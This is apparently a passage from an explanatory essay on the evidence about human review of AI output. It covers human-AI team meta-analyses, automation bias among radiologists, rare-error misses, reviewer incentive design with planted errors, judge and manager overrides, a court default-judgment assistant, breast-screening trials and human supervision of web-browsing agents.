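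The negative figure is probably a little too far below zero. Picking the better of two measured averages favours the one that chance improved. If people and AI were equally good and each average came from 50 participants or trials, chance alone would produce a *g* of about −0.08. The figure also rests on only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight unusual ones shrinks it to −0.20.

Results varied widely. About 94% of the variation in the comparison with the better performer reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, and crowdworkers, whom researchers pay small sums for online tasks, gained less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics of the experiments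 one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so these findings still need to be confirmed.

The review is itself machine output that needs checking. An agent built on another company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. Even with no errors in a sample of 30, up to about 10% of papers could still contain a wrong number.

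### Who is better at the task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review by the same team, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The average was similar, with combinations doing worse than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Combinations outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

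One set of experiments used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the bird pictures, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they must have rejected at least 5% of its correct answers, and more if they also fixed some of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

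The 2024 review is fairly direct evidence about final authority, because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems it covered. It supports premise 3 for tasks that people do better than the machine and counts against it for other tasks. As models improve, it will count against premise 3 for more tasks.

However, many participants were students or crowdworkers, and few of the experiments resembled professional review. A crowdworker guessing whether a stranger stayed at a hotel has nothing to check the guess against. An accountant who has the invoice and can call the supplier could do much better, even if the model is more accurate than the accountant working alone.

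### Trusting a wrong suggestion

Machine output can also mislead professionals. In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

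| Radiologists' experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Implied break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The catch rate is the radiologists' accuracy after a wrong suggestion, and the false-change rate is 100% minus their accuracy after a right one, so the break-even formula applies. Even the most experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. If the system had been wrong less than 28% of the time, their changes would have made the ratings less accurate.

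Those break-even rates concern BI-RADS categories, not cancers, and experts often disagree about neighbouring categories. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a real product. The experiment also compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so it can't separate the harm of getting an incorrect suggestion from the loss of a correct one.

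Experience may give more protection against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. On the scans with false markings, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable without the markings but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

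False reassurance seems harder to resist. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there were none. Readers also spent less time looking at the cancers, so the suggestion affected what they examined as well as how they judged it. This matches the fall that Shi and colleagues measured among online workers who saw a model's suggestions.

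### Errors that hardly ever happen

Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors simply because errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

But Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared if volunteers could take back their last answer, which suggests that many had pressed "no" out of habit and noticed too late. Other researchers have found that the effect persists in harder searches. It appears to arise partly because people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists' threshold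 for reporting cancer also shifts, without their noticing, when a program changes the share of cancers among the cases they read.

A stricter threshold also reduces false changes, so it could raise or lower the break-even rate. Suppose the invoice clerk catches 60% of errors and spoils 1% of correct fields when errors are common, but catches 30% and spoils 0.3% when they are rare. The break-even rate falls from 1.6% to 1.0%.

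The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. Taking over also requires skills that fade without practice, and operators need them when the situation is unusually difficult.

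Evidence on this loss of practice is mixed. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) discuss a study of experienced doctors who had begun to use AI in colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before it was introduced and 22.4% afterward. But the study included only 19 doctors, the patients differed between the two periods, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly.

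Research on pilots is more settled. Automation leaves their manual flying skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation and work out what has gone wrong. An invoice clerk who only approves entries might still type accurately but forget which suppliers print the pre-tax total first. Entering a few invoices from scratch every week would give the clerk some practice.

### Paying people to stay alert

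Keeping reviewers attentive also becomes more expensive as the machine improves, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. A firm that can't see how carefully someone checks has to reward the result, and when the machine is nearly always right, a careless reviewer gets nearly the same results as a careful one.

Suppose the firm pays the clerk a bonus for every field that is correct in the end. Checking takes five seconds, worth about €0.042 at €30 an hour, and catches 60% of errors. It raises the clerk's expected bonus by the bonus × 0.6 × the machine error rate. A clerk who cares only about money will check if that exceeds €0.042:

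| Machine error rate | Smallest bonus per correct field that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | €1.39 |
| 1% | €6.94 |
| 0.1% | €69.44 |

At a 1% error rate, the bonuses needed to motivate about €4,200 worth of work would come to about €690,000 a month. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that under any scheme where pay depends only on measured accuracy and can't fall below zero, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. This holds even if the scheme checks only a random sample of the work.

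Their solution is for the firm to replace a small share of the model's answers with wrong ones and pay the clerk a bonus for each planted error corrected. The reward for attention then depends on how many errors the firm plants, not on how many the model makes. If the firm plants errors in 1% of fields, a bonus of €6.94 for each one caught is enough. The clerk would catch about 600 of the 1,000 planted errors and earn about €4,200 a month in bonuses, which equals the value of the time. This cost stays the same even if the model becomes almost perfect.

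The proof assumes that reviewers know the machine's error rate and care only about pay and effort. Real clerks may also take pride in their work or worry about angering a supplier. The model also leaves out false changes, so it can't show whether the extra effort is worth paying for. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge how good the AI is. They choose how hard to work partly based on that belief, so a better AI doesn't necessarily make the team perform better.

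According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, a rational manager might delay adopting the better AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, rather than pay for vigilance. A more attractive option is an AI with predictable weak spots, so that people need to concentrate only on those. Someone who permanently wants a human to have the final say on every output would have to pay more for vigilance as its benefit falls.

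### Judges and managers who overrule the machine

Outside the laboratory, overrides have a poor record on average, with important exceptions. In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to striking details of a case.

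Hiring managers show a similar pattern. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li reported in 2018 on 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test made hires stay about 15% longer. The more often managers hired against its recommendations, the sooner their hires tended to leave, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from.

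Both studies measure decisions by a single outcome. A judge may release someone out of fairness, which a measure of misconduct doesn't capture, and a manager may care about more than how long a worker stays. But if people are given the final say for the sake of accuracy, these results suggest giving it only to those whose overrides have a good record, which would exclude most of the judges.

People can also notice when a machine has gone wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused a program to show some wrong risk scores. They found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff could judge the risk without the score because they had other information about the families, including what the caller had told them.

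### Court files with checkable quotations

Access to the evidence was also central to a careful recent trial. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the creditor by default, but staff first have to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026) worked with judges and attorneys at the Los Angeles court to build an assistant for this check.

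For each requirement, the assistant finds relevant passages in the file, and a program confirms that the quotations appear there. The assistant then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links its explanation to those passages, so a reviewer can open the original page and check.

The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each reviewed 12 cases against a list of seven requirements. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The gains were largest on requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. Errors on the balance owed fell by 62%.

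The 5.3-point gain is relative to people working alone. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant. The difference of about one point between the last two is not statistically significant. Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone avoided. The trial is good evidence for giving reviewers this kind of assistant, but only weak evidence that its output needs human review.

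The court's existing human check misses serious defects. Its attorneys have about four minutes for a case that averages 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The students, who had up to ten minutes and a checklist, did much better even without AI. Working alone, they rejected eight of the 11 cases with such defects, compared with nine for students with the assistant. The extra time and the checklist may have mattered more than the assistant for catching the worst cases.

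### Mammograms and a second pair of eyes

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial discussed earlier, is stronger evidence because it involved real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, while radiologists had 44% less reading to do. False alarms did not rise significantly. According to ReachMD's *AI-Supported Mammography Met Noninferiority For Interval Cancers* (2026), fewer of the cancers found between screenings had unfavourable characteristics.

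Lund University explains that the AI sorted scans by risk and also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. Sorting may help with the problem of rare targets. Suppose 10,000 scans contain 60 cancers, and the program puts 1,000 scans with 50 of the cancers in a high-risk pile. Cancers make up 5% of that pile, compared with 0.6% of all the scans. In the low-risk pile the share falls to about 0.1%, so a radiologist may be even more likely to miss the ten cancers there.

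Radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's marks while they worked, so review can succeed even when the reviewer sees the machine's answer. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to testing the AI alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and how a scan that any of the three flagged could go to a joint discussion. Karin Dembrower and colleagues reported in 2023 that, among 55,581 women, the two radiologists' flags led to 250 detected cancers and the AI's flags to 246. All three readers together found 269.

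The radiologists therefore found 23 cancers that the AI missed, and the AI found 19 that they missed. One would expect this from readers of similar skill who make partly different mistakes. It supports keeping radiologists for now, though in this design their opinion is not final when the AI disagrees, because the AI can send a scan for discussion by itself.

### Choosing what to ask people

Another approach is to ask people only for the judgements that the machine can't supply. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided a review into ten aspects, such as clarity, originality and whether the evidence supports the claims. An AI scored all ten, and a statistical model combined those scores with human judgements on a few aspects to predict the reviewers' average score.

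In the simplest version, the value of asking a person about one aspect is proportional to

*β*² × *v*

Here *v* is how much human judgements vary in ways that the AI's scores don't predict, and *β* is how strongly that variation affects the final score. If an AI always rates clarity two points higher than people do, *v* is zero, because subtracting two points corrects its ratings, but if it gives every paper an eight, *v* is large. Asking a person is worthwhile only if both *v* and *β* are large.

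With GPT-5-mini, predictions from the AI's scores alone missed the reviewers' average by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on three aspects (evidence, originality and significance) reduced the error to 0.475, compared with 0.481 when people judged all ten aspects. Having people judge the aspects where the AI seemed most likely to disagree with them gave noticeably worse predictions.

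Without human input, GPT-5-mini was nearly useless for screening papers. When asked directly for a decision, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected.

But no reviewer worked this way. An AI extracted the "human" judgements from old reviews, and the same reviewers gave the scores being predicted, so the results are probably optimistic. A prediction can also match the reviewers' scores and still misjudge the paper. The method never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess such aspects, even when the formula doesn't select them.

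### Accountants using AI at work

*Human + AI in Accounting*, a 2025 study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported about 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to other work, such as talking to clients and checking quality. Firms closed their monthly books about 7.5 days sooner and sorted transactions into about 12% more categories. Experienced accountants tended to step in when the AI's confidence was low, a form of selective referral.

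These results are encouraging for the invoice firm because the work is similar. But finer categories and faster closing don't necessarily mean fewer errors, and accountants who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. The study also doesn't show how the software would have performed without the accountants. Checking AI output also uses up some of the time it saves, as Gaetano (2026) reports in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*.

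### Designing a review that catches errors

Several of these results suggest that reviewers should form their own view before seeing the machine's. Readers in ScreenTrustCAD did so, and Tan and colleagues recommend it because the AI's reasoning can anchor a person's judgement. Forming a separate view takes longer than approving an answer, so an office may have time to do it only for risky cases and a random sample.

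Reviewers also need something to check against, as the hotline staff and the law students had. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and other research in which evidence they could verify made them less likely to accept them. A reviewer may therefore be more likely to miss an error when a model gives a persuasive reason for entering €1,000 than when it highlights the figure on the scan.

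Planted errors can show whether any of this works. Airports test their screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. If the clerk catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the catch rate for errors like those is between about 50% and 70%. Planting errors also makes errors more common among the fields the clerk reviews. The firm has to remove the planted errors the clerk misses, and it needs a separate set of fields known to be correct to measure how often the clerk wrongly changes them.

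Making planted errors resemble real ones is difficult. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. If the clerk misses 20% of planted typing errors but 50% of the model's own mistakes, the ratio is 2.5, and the planted errors make the review look much better than it is. Yin and colleagues suggest planting the AI's past mistakes. These are more realistic, but a firm needs to have caught them first, and mistakes from last year's model may not resemble this year's.

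### Supervising AI agents

Reviewing becomes harder when the machine carries out a long task instead of giving one answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise an agent that uses a web browser. The employees could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. The agent displayed a running account of its steps with screenshots.

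The person and the agent together got the task wrong in 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to completion. They failed once in nine attempts to add a pizza to an online order, but in 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family at an aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it although the browser showed only two.

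The researchers then tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of its steps and the most when shown a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, but a sensible plan can include a careless step that reviewers miss.

Their final design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it (a *g* of −0.65 for time), but were not meaningfully more accurate (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With so few participants, these estimates are rough, but they are a reason not to judge an oversight tool by how quickly people use it or how confident they feel.

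*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. Users who have to approve one request after another stop reading them carefully, and the agent produces more reasoning and actions than anyone can follow. Users also lose practice at the work they are supposed to judge. The paper recommends interfaces that slow people down at important moments, rotation of reviewers, and regular work without the agent. These proposals draw on decades of automation research, but the paper doesn't test them on agents.

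Some failures of supervision had more to do with deciding what counted as an error than with missing one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw participants change their minds about what they wanted during the task, and one participant noticed a mistake but thought it acceptable. The researchers expect human review to remain important for this reason, even as models improve. A more accurate agent would still need to learn that the user had changed the goal, but the user could tell it without approving each step.
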